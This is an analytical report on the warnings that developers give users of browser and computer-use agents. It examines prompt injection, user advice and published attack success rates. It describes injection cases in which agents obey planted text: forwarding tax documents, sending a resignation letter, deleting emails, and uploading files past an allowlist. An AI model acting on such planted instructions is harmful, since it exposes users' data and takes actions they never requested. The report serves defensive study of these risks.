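# Warnings to users about what computer-use and browsing agents can still get wrong

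## What a residual-risk warning is and how to judge one

A residual-risk warning is a statement to users about what a product may still get wrong despite its developer's safeguards. Developers now attach such warnings to computer-use agents and browser agents. A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. A browser agent reads and acts on web pages for a user, often inside the user's own browser. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity have released browser agents.

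The usual warning is that strangers can plant instructions in web pages and emails, that no known defence stops every such attack, and that users should keep the agent away from sensitive accounts. Critics reply that this leaves ordinary people to manage a danger they can hardly see. The dispute is over whether the warnings inform users or mainly shift responsibility to them. The answer depends partly on how the agents work.

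### How a browser agent works

Every such agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the loop step by step. A program sends the user's request to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The program carries out the action and sends back the result, often a new screenshot, and the model replies with the next action. This repeats without the user's involvement until the model answers in plain text. The model can request several actions in one reply, so Anthropic advises programmers who want a human to confirm important steps to put the check before each action.

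Some agents receive the text structure of a page, with an identifier for each button and link, and reply with the identifier of the one to click. Others receive a picture of the page and reply with screen coordinates, and some combine the two, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing agents in browsers. The user typically sees an ordinary browser with an assistant in a side panel. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how the browser keeps a running history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its replies, and uses it as context for each new step. When the agent reads a stranger's email, the email is added to the same history as the user's request.

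The agent also acts with the user's logins. When a person signs in to a website, the browser stores a cookie, and the site treats later requests that carry the cookie, including the agent's, as that person's own. Browsers have a rule, the same-origin policy, that stops a script on one site from reading the pages of another. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that an agent acting with the user's logins forms a channel between sites that the browser otherwise keeps apart, because it can read a page on one site and act on a different site in its next step.

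### Why a stranger's text can act as a command

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in a page, email or file, and an agent obeys them as if its user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to how language models process text. Database engines handle commands and data differently, so programmers could defeat SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command, by forcing the engine to keep the two apart. A language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to favour the user's words, or mark outside content as data, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data.

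Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. In the original case, which Hossen retells, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file and let its caller name the output file. A caller who named the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it, because nothing checked whether the compiler's permission was meant to be used on the caller's chosen file. Similarly, a browser agent acts with the authority of the user's login, while a web page can choose the target. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" and that developers can therefore only reduce the risk.

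Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The added sentence is a claim, not an instruction, and it may be true. When the agent has to decide, it often has no evidence to tell a real approval from a forged one, so it risks either accepting a forgery or disregarding a real approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian infer, in what they call an informal argument, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this sort without also blocking some legitimate requests. The argument is strong where the user has given the agent wide discretion, but much weaker for the many everyday tasks that call for no outward action.

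### The tax-documents example

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's Atlas browser, contains a hypothetical case of this kind. A user asks the agent to review unread emails and summarise the key points. One email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker's address. The agent opens the email because the task requires it, follows the instruction and sends the documents. Suppose the documents were in the same mailbox. Three parties had a chance to prevent the loss.

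| Moment | Developer | User | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Build the agent so that it cannot send mail while it reads mail | Keep the agent out of the mailbox | |
| The email arrives | | | The mail provider filters it out |
| The agent reads it | Train the model to resist planted instructions; scan incoming text for them | Watch, and stop the task if the agent strays | |
| The agent tries to forward the documents | Block the action, or pause and ask the user | Refuse the request | |
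| The request reaches the mail service | | | The service rejects an action outside the user's task |

The measures in the user's column offer less protection than they appear to. In the same post, OpenAI advises users to choose logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without saved logins, when a task needs no account; to check confirmation requests, in which the agent pauses to ask for approval; and to give narrow instructions. Logged-out mode doesn't help here because the agent needs access to the mailbox to summarise it, and the instruction was already narrow. That leaves the confirmation request, which the user can refuse only if the developer's software produces one.

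The developer's measures vary in strength. Training and scanning lower the odds of a successful attack. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help article for the company's browser agent, describes automatic checks on incoming content and on each action, but still cautions that the risk "is not zero". David C puts more trust in limits that do not depend on the model's judgement, and passes on a simple rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading strangers' mail would then be unable to send any. The drawback is that the same agent could not read an invitation and answer it, but a user who wants only a summary loses nothing. The model's own judgement is a poor substitute for such limits. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an openly available model a read-only email task, it sent a reply anyway in about half the cases.

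Hossen built a version of the last safeguard in the table. Before the agent started, a test server recorded which approvals the user's task allowed, and it then refused all others. The agent followed the planted note and sent the request in all 70 attack runs, and the server rejected it each time. Hossen tested requests to grant account access and to change where a service sends its data, but did not test email. A real mail service would first need a reliable record of what the user had asked for. Still, the result shows that a loss can be preventable even when the agent is easy to fool.

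### Where warnings appear and who reads them

The user in the example could have seen a warning in at least six places. A launch post reaches journalists, enthusiasts and prospective customers, but it may contain little about risk. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, complained that OpenAI's launch post for Atlas mostly left the discussion of prompt injection to an earlier product's system card. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product, and its readers are probably researchers and security staff. The fullest account Willison had seen of Atlas's risks came later, in a long social media post by OpenAI's chief information security officer.

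Developer documentation reaches programmers. Anthropic asks them to inform end users of the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use in their own products, so what the end user learns depends on another company. A help article reaches people who look for it. The terms of service apply to every user, but probably very few read them before something goes wrong. A label or notice inside the product has the best chance of reaching everyone who uses the feature. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes notices that appear when a user connects ChatGPT to another app and explain what data is at stake and what could go wrong.

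Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, reviewed two decades of experiments and found that warnings work best when they appear close to the hazard in time and space. In one experiment they cite, 98% of participants noticed a warning fixed to the file cabinet they were working with. A static disclaimer, shown once or kept on a separate page, is far from the hazard. An interruptive alert stops the task until the user responds, but Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, cautions that frequent alerts about minor dangers can teach people to ignore the serious ones as well.

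### When a warning informs

A warning is informative if it is true and specific, and if users notice it, understand it, and can follow it with reasonable effort. It is true if the risk it states matches the product's risk as people use it. This condition alone is easy to meet, because "the agent may make mistakes" is true of every agent.

According to Wogalter and colleagues, an effective warning contains a signal word such as "caution", the hazard, its consequences, and instructions for avoiding it. A specific warning for the mailbox task might read: "Caution: an email that the agent reads may cause it to send your documents to a stranger. If the agent asks to send something you did not ask it to send, refuse."

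A warning can fail at any of several steps. In Cranor's account, people must see the message, pay attention to it for long enough, understand it, know what to do, remember it later and recognise the situation in which it applies. Someone who read a help article in March may have forgotten it by June, or may not recognise that it applies when they ask an agent for a summary. An alert shown at the moment of sending doesn't rely on the user's memory.

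The condition about the burden on the user has a precedent at Microsoft. *Helping Engineers Design NEAT Security Warnings*, by Reeder, Kowalczyk and Shostack, advises software engineers to make warnings necessary, explained, actionable and tested. According to The Register (2012), "actionable" means that engineers should show a warning only if the user could realistically take steps that lead to the right decision, both when an attack is under way and when none is. In the tax case, a pause that displays the recipient and the attachments meets that standard, but a bare "Allow the agent to continue?" does not, because it looks the same whether or not there is an attack. Advice to keep the agent out of email altogether would prevent the loss, but the user would have to give up the whole task. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on whether the developer promoted the agent for such work.

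### When a warning shifts responsibility

A warning shifts responsibility to users if it replaces a safeguard that the developer could have supplied. This test is based on product safety law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), on machinery, requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design as far as possible, then add protective measures, and only then "inform users of the residual risks". The EU's AI Act sets the same order for systems it classes as high-risk and also requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", as the European Commission's *Article 9* page on the Act shows. For browser agents in general, this order is an analogy rather than a legal requirement.

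American tort law has been inconsistent on this point. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on dangerous designs, contrasts an older rule, under which a warning could make up for a design flaw, with a newer one that requires the safer design wherever a manufacturer can reasonably adopt it. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), the Texas Supreme Court held that an adequate warning does not by itself prove a product free of defects, even though the injured man could have avoided harm by following the tyre's warnings.

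A missing safeguard doesn't count against a developer if adding it would make the product useless, or if the decision depends on knowledge that only the user has. Cranor accepts that people can judge better than software whether an email attachment is suspicious in its context. Likewise, only the user may know that an unfamiliar address belongs to a new accountant.

A warning also shifts responsibility if it makes users bear losses they could not have prevented. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative web pages, argues that without clear rules set in advance, responsibility falls by default on the users least able to manage the risk. In the tax case, much depends on whether the agent paused to ask for approval. A user who saw the attacker's address and approved the sending had a fair chance to stop it, but a user who asked for a summary and saw no approval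 request had no such chance. A term that makes users answerable for everything the agent does, such as the one in Anthropic's help article, would, as written, hold both users responsible.

A warning can inform users and also shift responsibility onto them. For example, "Check every confirmation request before you approve it" is true, specific and easy to follow. But if the developer could have prevented the agent from sending anything while it writes a summary, the user is also doing the work of a missing safeguard. Better wording would improve the advice, but the user would still have to do that work.

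Different tests of a warning call for different evidence. Developers' documents show what users could have read and how specific it was, but not whether anyone read it. Attack tests help show whether a warning is true, but only for the attacks the testers tried. Product settings show which safeguards a developer had ready and which it left for users to switch on. Experiments can measure whether people notice and understand a warning, though participants usually have less at stake than they would in real use. Surveys and usage records indicate whether people follow the advice in ordinary life, but often not why. Contracts set out who is supposed to bear a loss, and the law determines how far those terms hold.

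## What the documents tell users

Anthropic wrote its early warnings about computer use for programmers. It released the feature in October 2024 as a beta for other companies to build into their own software, so most readers of its documentation were not the people whose email was at risk. In a 2025 edition, Anthropic advised programmers to take four precautions: run the agent with few privileges in a virtual machine or container, which separates it from the rest of the computer; keep account logins and other sensitive data away from it; restrict it to an approved list of websites; and have a human confirm any decision with real consequences. Anthropic also stated that Claude will in some circumstances follow a command it finds in content "even if it conflicts with the user's instructions".

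Anthropic then asked programmers to "inform end users of relevant risks and obtain their consent" before enabling computer use in their products. It repeats the request in the 2026 edition. If a travel company builds a booking agent on Claude, its customers learn about prompt injection only if the company's programmers read the security notes and pass them on, and whoever designs the sign-up screen includes them. Anthropic doesn't specify which risks are relevant or what counts as consent, so a ticked box under a long text might be enough. Customers can't check the other precautions either, because the booking page doesn't show whether the agent runs in a separate machine. Programmers can also ask Anthropic to turn off its automatic scan for planted instructions, an option meant partly for products that run without human oversight.

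In the 2025 edition, when the scan flagged a screenshot, it steered the model to ask the user for confirmation. The scan now, in the 2026 edition, steers the model to check whether the instruction really came from the person directing it, which it can do without asking anyone. The security notes have also replaced the four precautions with a general instruction to isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions, although Anthropic still supplies a sample program that runs in a container.

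### Warnings addressed to the public

OpenAI released its first browser agent, Operator, to the public on 23 January 2025, starting with Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) contains almost no advice to users, and most of its safety section describes restrictions built into the product. Operator declined banking transactions, handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, asked for approval before sending an email or placing an order, and required close supervision on email and financial sites. OpenAI wrote of the remaining risk that "no system is flawless and this is still a research preview". It was franker with specialists in Operator's system card, where it called robustness against attackers "still an open research problem", a passage Willison (2025) drew attention to.

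ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator on 17 July 2025, kept most of these restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) also told users to weigh the risks of giving the agent information, and to disable connectors, which link ChatGPT to apps such as Gmail, when a task did not need them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was blunter on social media, where, according to PC Gamer, he called the agent experimental and said he would not yet trust it with high-stakes tasks or much personal information. He expected attackers to trick agents "in ways we can't predict". However, the first task OpenAI suggested in the launch post involved personal information, since it asked the agent to look through the user's calendar and prepare a briefing on upcoming client meetings.

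The Atlas browser followed on 21 October 2025. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI said its safeguards "will not stop every attack" and recommended using logged-out mode and monitoring the agent. It also invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history. Within two days, Fortune (2025) quoted Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, calling prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". In the statement that Willison reproduced, Stuckey gave more specific advice than the launch post, recommending logged-in mode only for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". On 22 December, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to "scams and social engineering on the web".

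Anthropic brought a general agent to non-programmers on 12 January 2026 with Claude Cowork, which works on a user's files and apps as well as on the web. In the announcement, Anthropic described agent safety as "still an active area of development in the industry" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*). Its advice has since grown much longer. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* has ten numbered recommendations. A separate help article covers Claude in Chrome, an extension that works in the user's own browser, and another, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, covers Cowork's own browser.

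OpenAI retired its Atlas browser, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the last day and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* is the help article for OpenAI's browser that runs on a remote computer. *Codex Chrome extension*, a guide in OpenAI's developer documentation, covers work in the user's own signed-in Chrome.

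The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's warnings. Google, Microsoft and Perplexity write their own, which may differ.

| Product and date | Does the developer call the problem unsolved? | Sites or data to avoid | Supervision requested | Where the text appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude computer use, 2025 | Not in those words; vulnerabilities "may persist" | Account logins and other sensitive data; websites not on an approved list | A human confirms consequential decisions | Developer documentation |
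| Claude computer use, 2026 | Not in those words; Claude sometimes follows commands in content | Sensitive data and actions, in general terms | Left to the programmer | Developer documentation |
| Operator, January 2025 | Yes, in the system card only | None named; the agent declines banking transactions | Watch the agent on email and financial sites; approve significant actions | Launch post, system card |
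| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No; safeguards "significantly reduce risk" | Connectors that the task does not need | Watch critical tasks such as sending email; approve consequential actions | Launch post |
| Atlas, October to December 2025 | Yes, in Stuckey's statement and the December post | Logged-in access that the task does not need | Monitor the agent; review confirmation requests | Launch post, help article, social media, security post |
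| Claude Cowork, October 2026 | No; the chances of an attack are "still non-zero" | Files with financial documents, credentials or personal records; untrusted sites | Watch for unexpected patterns; stay close to consequential tasks; review scheduled runs afterwards | Help article |
| Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | No; "The risk is not zero" | Financial, legal and medical matters; sensitive work accounts; other people's personal information | Stay alert for odd behaviour; review proposed actions | Help article |
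| Cowork's built-in browser, November 2026 | No; safeguards "can't remove" the risk | Financial accounts, medical information, other people's personal data | Stay close to consequential tasks; stop if something looks off | Help article |
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | No; safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" | None named | Check addresses, screenshots and confirmation requests | Help article |
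| Codex Chrome extension, undated | No | Secrets and highly sensitive data, unless the task requires them | Be present to review each prompt | Developer documentation |

### How much the developers admit

Warning users that some risk remains does not tell them that nobody knows how to remove it. Someone who reads only that safeguards "do not eliminate every risk" may expect the next update to fix the problem, as with an ordinary software bug. OpenAI has told the public otherwise, but in a system card, a social media post by its security chief and a long article about training an automated attacker. Its help article for the cloud browser, which users are more likely to consult, has the milder wording. Press coverage can bring the stronger warning to more users, as Nolan (2025) did by reporting the December admission in *Fortune*, but it reaches only those who read it.

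Anthropic is also more direct with programmers. It tells them that in some circumstances Claude "follows commands found in content". But in its help article for Claude in Chrome, it writes that Claude "may interpret" planted instructions as legitimate requests, and that the chance of an attack is above zero. Both statements are true, but a chance above zero could mean anything from a very rare attack to a weekly one.

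The two companies are more specific about consequences. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking to-do list containing invisible text that tells Claude to retrieve the user's bank statements and copy them into the document. For Cowork, it describes an email containing an instruction to transfer $1,000. OpenAI warned Atlas users that an attack could steal data from sites where they were logged in. Readers can learn from these help articles what could go wrong, but not how likely it is, because the articles don't estimate how often attackers try, or succeed, against ordinary users. The attack success rate that Anthropic quotes comes from its own tests.

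### The comparison with scams

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which makes an unfamiliar danger easier to understand. Most people know that fraudsters change their methods when old ones stop working, and that banks and email providers can make fraud rarer and harder to commit but can't end it. The same is true of prompt injection, so the comparison also shows why a single software update won't fix the problem.

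Comparing prompt injection to a scam is misleading about who is deceived. The victim of a scam reads the message, and so can learn to distrust urgent requests and odd sender addresses, but in a prompt injection attack the agent reads the message and the user may never see it. Nolan describes commands hidden in text that people cannot see but an AI system can read. A user could be expert at spotting fraudulent emails and still lose their tax documents to one that they never opened. OpenAI recognises this difference in the same post, explaining that the attacker targets the agent "instead of phishing humans". In *Understanding prompt injections*, its page of general advice, OpenAI also distinguishes scams, which are meant to trick people, from prompt injections, which are meant to trick AIs. But it does not tell users that their own wariness therefore protects them much less than it does against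 a scam.

A closer comparison than scams would be an assistant who holds the keys to an office and falls for a con while the employer is out. The employer's caution matters at two moments, when handing over the keys and when checking the assistant's work. A developer can also retrain an agent to resist a new trick much faster than anyone could teach the public to resist a new fraud. In December 2025, OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of attacks, and the company sent a retrained model to every Atlas user. But having many users on the same model could also help attackers, since text that fools one user's agent will probably fool many others. The developer therefore has far more influence than any user over how often the agent falls for a trick.

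### Advice to limit access

An attack succeeds only if the agent reads the planted text, treats it as a command, reaches something valuable and completes the action the attacker wants. Most of the companies' advice can be sorted by which of these steps it could help prevent.

Limiting an agent's access can help in two ways. An agent that visits only trusted sites is less likely to read a planted instruction. It may still read and obey one, but it will find little to steal if the user keeps it logged out, runs it in a separate browser profile without sensitive logins, disables unneeded connectors, or keeps it away from banking and medical sites. These restrictions are the most dependable part of the advice because they do not require the agent to resist the attack or the user to notice it.

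Anthropic gives the clearest explanation in its article on Cowork. A successful attack requires that Claude can both read material from outside the user's "trust boundary", the sources the user considers safe, and take actions that could harm the user. Removing either condition makes an attack harder. To apply this, a user must know where text from strangers can appear. OpenAI's list includes emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents and forums, many of which people open every day on sites they trust. Anthropic's article on Claude in Chrome advises against sites with "user-generated content from unknown sources". Taken literally, that advice rules out most mailboxes and social networks, and any shop with customer reviews.

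Users also need to know what each setting covers. In Cowork, a user can restrict the agent's internet access, but Anthropic notes that this restriction does not cover web search or Claude in Chrome. When Claude operates the desktop, it can use only the apps the user has approved, but a link it clicks in one of them will open even if it opens in an app the user has not approved. Someone who set these limits without reading the notes could reasonably think they block more than they do.

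Anthropic leaves many limits on agent use up to users. Claude in Chrome blocks adult sites and known piracy sites, and it asks permission before opening financial ones. The article mentions no similar check for legal, medical or sensitive work sites, although Anthropic "strongly" advises against using the agent on them. One argument for leaving the choice to users is that some will accept the risk, and a general block would stop them. But recognising the sites can't be the only difficulty, because Cowork's built-in browser already labels banking and email sites when it offers to import a user's logins. It lists those sites first, with every site already selected. The software could use the same labels to leave them out unless the user adds them.

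OpenAI's advice on access has fallen behind its products. In November 2026 its general page still recommended logged-out mode in Atlas, three months after the browser's planned last day. The cloud browser partly makes up for this by starting without any of the user's existing logins. It could not sign in to websites until August 2026. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) points out that a lasting signed-in session is what makes attacks on AI browsers dangerous. The login carries over to later tasks until it expires or the user clears it, so if someone signs in to compare electricity plans, the agent may still have access to that account when it visits an unfamiliar site the following week.

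In its help article for the cloud browser, OpenAI names no sites to avoid. Its suggestions include signing in to a utility account, tracking a package through a connected email account and updating records in accounting software. In *Using your computer and browser*, a beginner's walkthrough, OpenAI suggests filling out forms on sites where the user is already signed in. The walkthrough does not mention prompt injection, so a user who learned the feature there would have no particular reason to look for a warning.

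### Advice to supervise the agent

Supervision can help after the agent has obeyed a planted instruction, but the user has to see what the agent is doing, recognise that something is wrong and stop it before it finishes the harmful action.

OpenAI built the first of these requirements into Operator. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a watch mode for sites such as email services, where a mistake could expose sensitive information. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused, and a message asked the user to monitor the site before it would continue. This was stronger than advice because the user could not forget it. It ensured that someone was there, but not that they were paying attention or understood what they saw.

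The advice to supervise the agent also conflicts with a main attraction of these products, their ability to work unattended. Anthropic recommends Cowork's built-in browser for users who want to "hand off the web part of a task and keep working". OpenAI advertises that its cloud browser keeps working after the user closes their computer. A user who has left is protected by the agent's pauses for a sign-in or confirmation. The advice to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site is of little use to them.

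Anthropic is fairly open about these limits. It tells Cowork users to look for unexpected patterns rather than expect to check every command, and warns that Claude could act on planted instructions "before you notice". It also says that scheduled tasks, which run when nobody is watching, should not touch sensitive files, send messages or make purchases, and that users should review the results after each run. That is sound advice, but a review can only discover a loss after it happens, so the protection comes from keeping these tasks harmless. Atlas users got a much vaguer instruction to use caution and monitor the agent. Willison complained that the main defence appeared to be a user who watches carefully "at all times".

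### Advice to review confirmation requests

A confirmation request comes just before the action takes effect, so it is the user's last chance to prevent a loss. Responding to these requests takes much less attention than constant supervision, because the agent tells the user when to look. OpenAI advises users to check that the action is correct and that any information being shared is appropriate.

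OpenAI has published more specific guidance. In July 2026, it told users of the cloud browser to check the website and intended recipient, the details of the item or booking, any changes to prices or accounts, and the action ChatGPT proposed to take. A user who followed that list in the tax-documents case would have seen that the recipient's address was a stranger's. By November, OpenAI had replaced the list in the help article with an instruction to check "website addresses, sign-in previews, screenshots, and confirmation requests", without explaining what to look for in a request. The advice became less specific during the same period in which OpenAI began allowing the agent to sign in to accounts, where mistakes can do more harm.

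Reviewing confirmation requests helps only if the agent makes them. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks that called for a confirmation and found that it asked for one 92% of the time on average. OpenAI treated these tests as a check on the model's own mistakes. In a separate trial of 100 typical tasks without safeguards, Operator made 13 errors, five of them hard to reverse or potentially serious, including an email sent to the wrong person. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such errors by about 90%.

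Attacks are a harder case because OpenAI trains the model to ask for approval, so the request depends partly on the judgement of the same model that the attacker is trying to mislead. A planted text that persuades the agent to forward a document might also persuade it that the user has already agreed. The 92% figure therefore doesn't show how often the model would ask during an attack, and it comes from a model that OpenAI has since replaced. A rule enforced by separate software would not have this weakness. Cowork may have such a rule for deleting files, since Anthropic promises that Claude will always ask before a permanent deletion, even when the user has turned off all other approvals. Anthropic makes no such promise for sending messages.

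The request must also show enough for the user to judge it. In the December post, OpenAI described an attack on Atlas that its automated attacker had found. The user asked for an out-of-office reply, but while working on it the agent came across a planted email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user would have noticed the attack immediately if a request had shown the recipient and the full letter, but might have missed it if the request had asked only whether to send the message, because they were expecting the agent to write one.

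### Advice to give narrow instructions

OpenAI advises against prompts such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent. When deciding whether to treat an emailed payment request as a command, an agent given that prompt may see it as part of the job, while an agent asked only for a summary can more easily recognise it as a distraction.

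Giving narrow instructions is the easiest advice to follow, because users need to know only what they want and don't have to watch the agent or understand the attack. But it offers weak protection. The model reads the instruction as text alongside the attacker's text, so a narrow instruction can make the attacker's text less persuasive without preventing the agent from acting on it. OpenAI's own examples show this, since the users in the tax-documents and resignation cases both made specific requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's test of a read-only email task also supports this. OpenAI acknowledges that narrow instructions do not eliminate the risk.

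OpenAI's promotion of the product has not always matched its advice to users. In an illustration in the Atlas launch post, a user taking the kids to the beach asks the agent to "grab the usual beach-day stuff", and the agent picks the items and explains its choices. This use is appealing because the user does not have to spell everything out, but two months later OpenAI asked users to do so.

### Willison's objection

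When Anthropic launched Cowork, its help page told users to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, objected two days before a serious example became public. He did not think it "fair to tell regular non-programmer users to watch out for" actions they have no training to recognise. In the same post, he called the company's warnings honest, because no developer can guarantee that a future attack will not get through.

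The sentence he objected to was still in the Cowork article in October 2026, but Anthropic now adds more concrete signs. It tells Cowork users to ask whether Claude is opening files or websites they did not mention, and whether the task is growing beyond what they requested. The article on Claude in Chrome tells users to watch for Claude suddenly discussing unrelated topics, visiting unexpected websites or requesting sensitive information. Similarly, OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to stop if ChatGPT opens the wrong account or page.

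These signs partly answer the objection. Users don't need to be programmers or know what prompt injection is to notice that an agent asked to compare hotels has opened their bank's website. The instruction to stop the task immediately is also clear.

But some attacks would produce none of the signs listed for Claude in Chrome. In the tax-documents case, the agent stays in the mailbox where the user sent it, does not change the subject, and has no need to ask for sensitive information because the documents are already there. The example that followed Willison's post was even harder to spot. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork by default could send data only to an approved list of internet addresses, which included Anthropic's own. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor showed that planted instructions could make the agent upload a user's files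 to Anthropic's servers with the attacker's access key, so that the attacker could collect them later. A user watching for unexpected websites would have seen, at most, a connection to Anthropic.

The signs can also appear when nothing is wrong. An agent researching a holiday has to open many websites the user never mentioned. When Willison asked Cowork which of his draft articles were closest to publication, it ran 44 web searches to find out what he had already published. Users who stopped the task at every unfamiliar site would get little done, and those who learned to ignore the signs would be less likely to react to a real attack.

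Anthropic's question about whether the task is growing beyond the request is the most useful sign. Users can apply it without technical knowledge, and it covers the tax-documents case, since forwarding a file is not part of writing a summary. Willison's objection still holds for the rest of what Anthropic asks, because the user must be looking at the screen at the right moment and react before the agent finishes, which Anthropic warns may not be possible.

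## What attack tests show about the remaining risk

Anthropic and OpenAI tell users that some attacks will succeed. To measure how many, testers plant instructions in pages and emails, give an agent a task that leads it to them, and record how often it does what the attacker wants, which is called the attack success rate. Anthropic has published several such rates for its browser agent. OpenAI gave none in its December 2025 post on the security of Atlas.

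### Anthropic's tests of its browser agent

In August 2025, Anthropic offered a trial version of its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, which announced the trial, reports that 23.6% of 123 test attacks, covering 29 scenarios, succeeded. In one, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared out and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added new safeguards, this attack failed and the overall success rate fell to 11.2%.

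Anthropic measured the 11.2% rate, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate", in the extension's riskiest setting. This was an autonomous mode in which Claude could act without a person's approval, and Anthropic did not recommend it to users. People who kept the default setting had a further chance to refuse an action, but how much this helped depended on how carefully they read each request.

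Anthropic also tested four kinds of attack that use parts of a page people rarely see, such as hidden form fields. The new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero, but Anthropic said it still needed to look for other kinds of attack before a wider release.

By November 2025, Anthropic was using a tougher test, in which an automated attacker tried and combined many techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. With Anthropic's improved safeguards on, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model. With the old safeguards, 10.7% succeeded against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, since they alone brought Sonnet 4's rate down to 2.0%. Anthropic then opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan, while cautioning that a 1% rate is still a "meaningful risk".

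In the November 2026 help article for Claude in Chrome, Anthropic gave users a much lower figure: its current configuration, with Claude Opus 4.8, reduced attack success rates to "less than 0.08%" in internal tests that combine known effective techniques. The article does not give the number of attacks or explain what counted as an attack.

Anthropic reported even better results for a later model, Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, its system card says no attacks on browser agents succeeded across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection test. *Fable and Mythos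 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card published in November for those two later models.

Zero failures in 129 test scenarios does not rule out a small risk. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, an agent with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass all of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic also chose the scenarios, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the attacks criminals will try.

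### Why the rates do not form one trend

Anthropic changed the test as well as the product, so the drop from 11.2% to 1.4% and then 0.08% doesn't show that the extension became 140 times safer in little over a year.

| Product or model | Test | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome extension, August 2025 | 123 attacks in 29 scenarios, autonomous mode | Successful attacks | 11.2% |
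| Chrome extension with Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | Successful attempts | 1.4% |
| Chrome extension with Opus 4.8, help article in November 2026 | Known effective techniques | Not specified | Under 0.08% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
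| Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | Successful attacks | 0% |

Opus 4.8 appears twice in the table, with rates of under 0.08% and 5.5%. Both can be correct because they come from different tests. The company that built the extension measured the lower rate with all its safeguards on. The higher rate comes from a broader set of tasks, where the attacker had 15 chances.

A success rate per attempt can also hide how an agent's failures are distributed. Suppose the November 2025 test included 3,000 attempts, a number within the range Anthropic gives, across 30 environments. A rate of 1.4% would then mean 42 successful attacks. These could all have occurred in one environment, with the agent resisting every attack in the other 29, or they could have been spread across all 30, in which case an attacker who kept trying could eventually succeed in any of them.

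The success rate of attacks also depends on the type of task. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A user who read only the coding result would not learn how vulnerable the model is when it clicks through websites.

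Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. The rate fell from 10.7% to 1.4% in Anthropic's adaptive test, and from 5.5% to 2.0% in Gray Swan's. Both are real improvements, but far smaller than a factor of 140.

### Tests by outsiders

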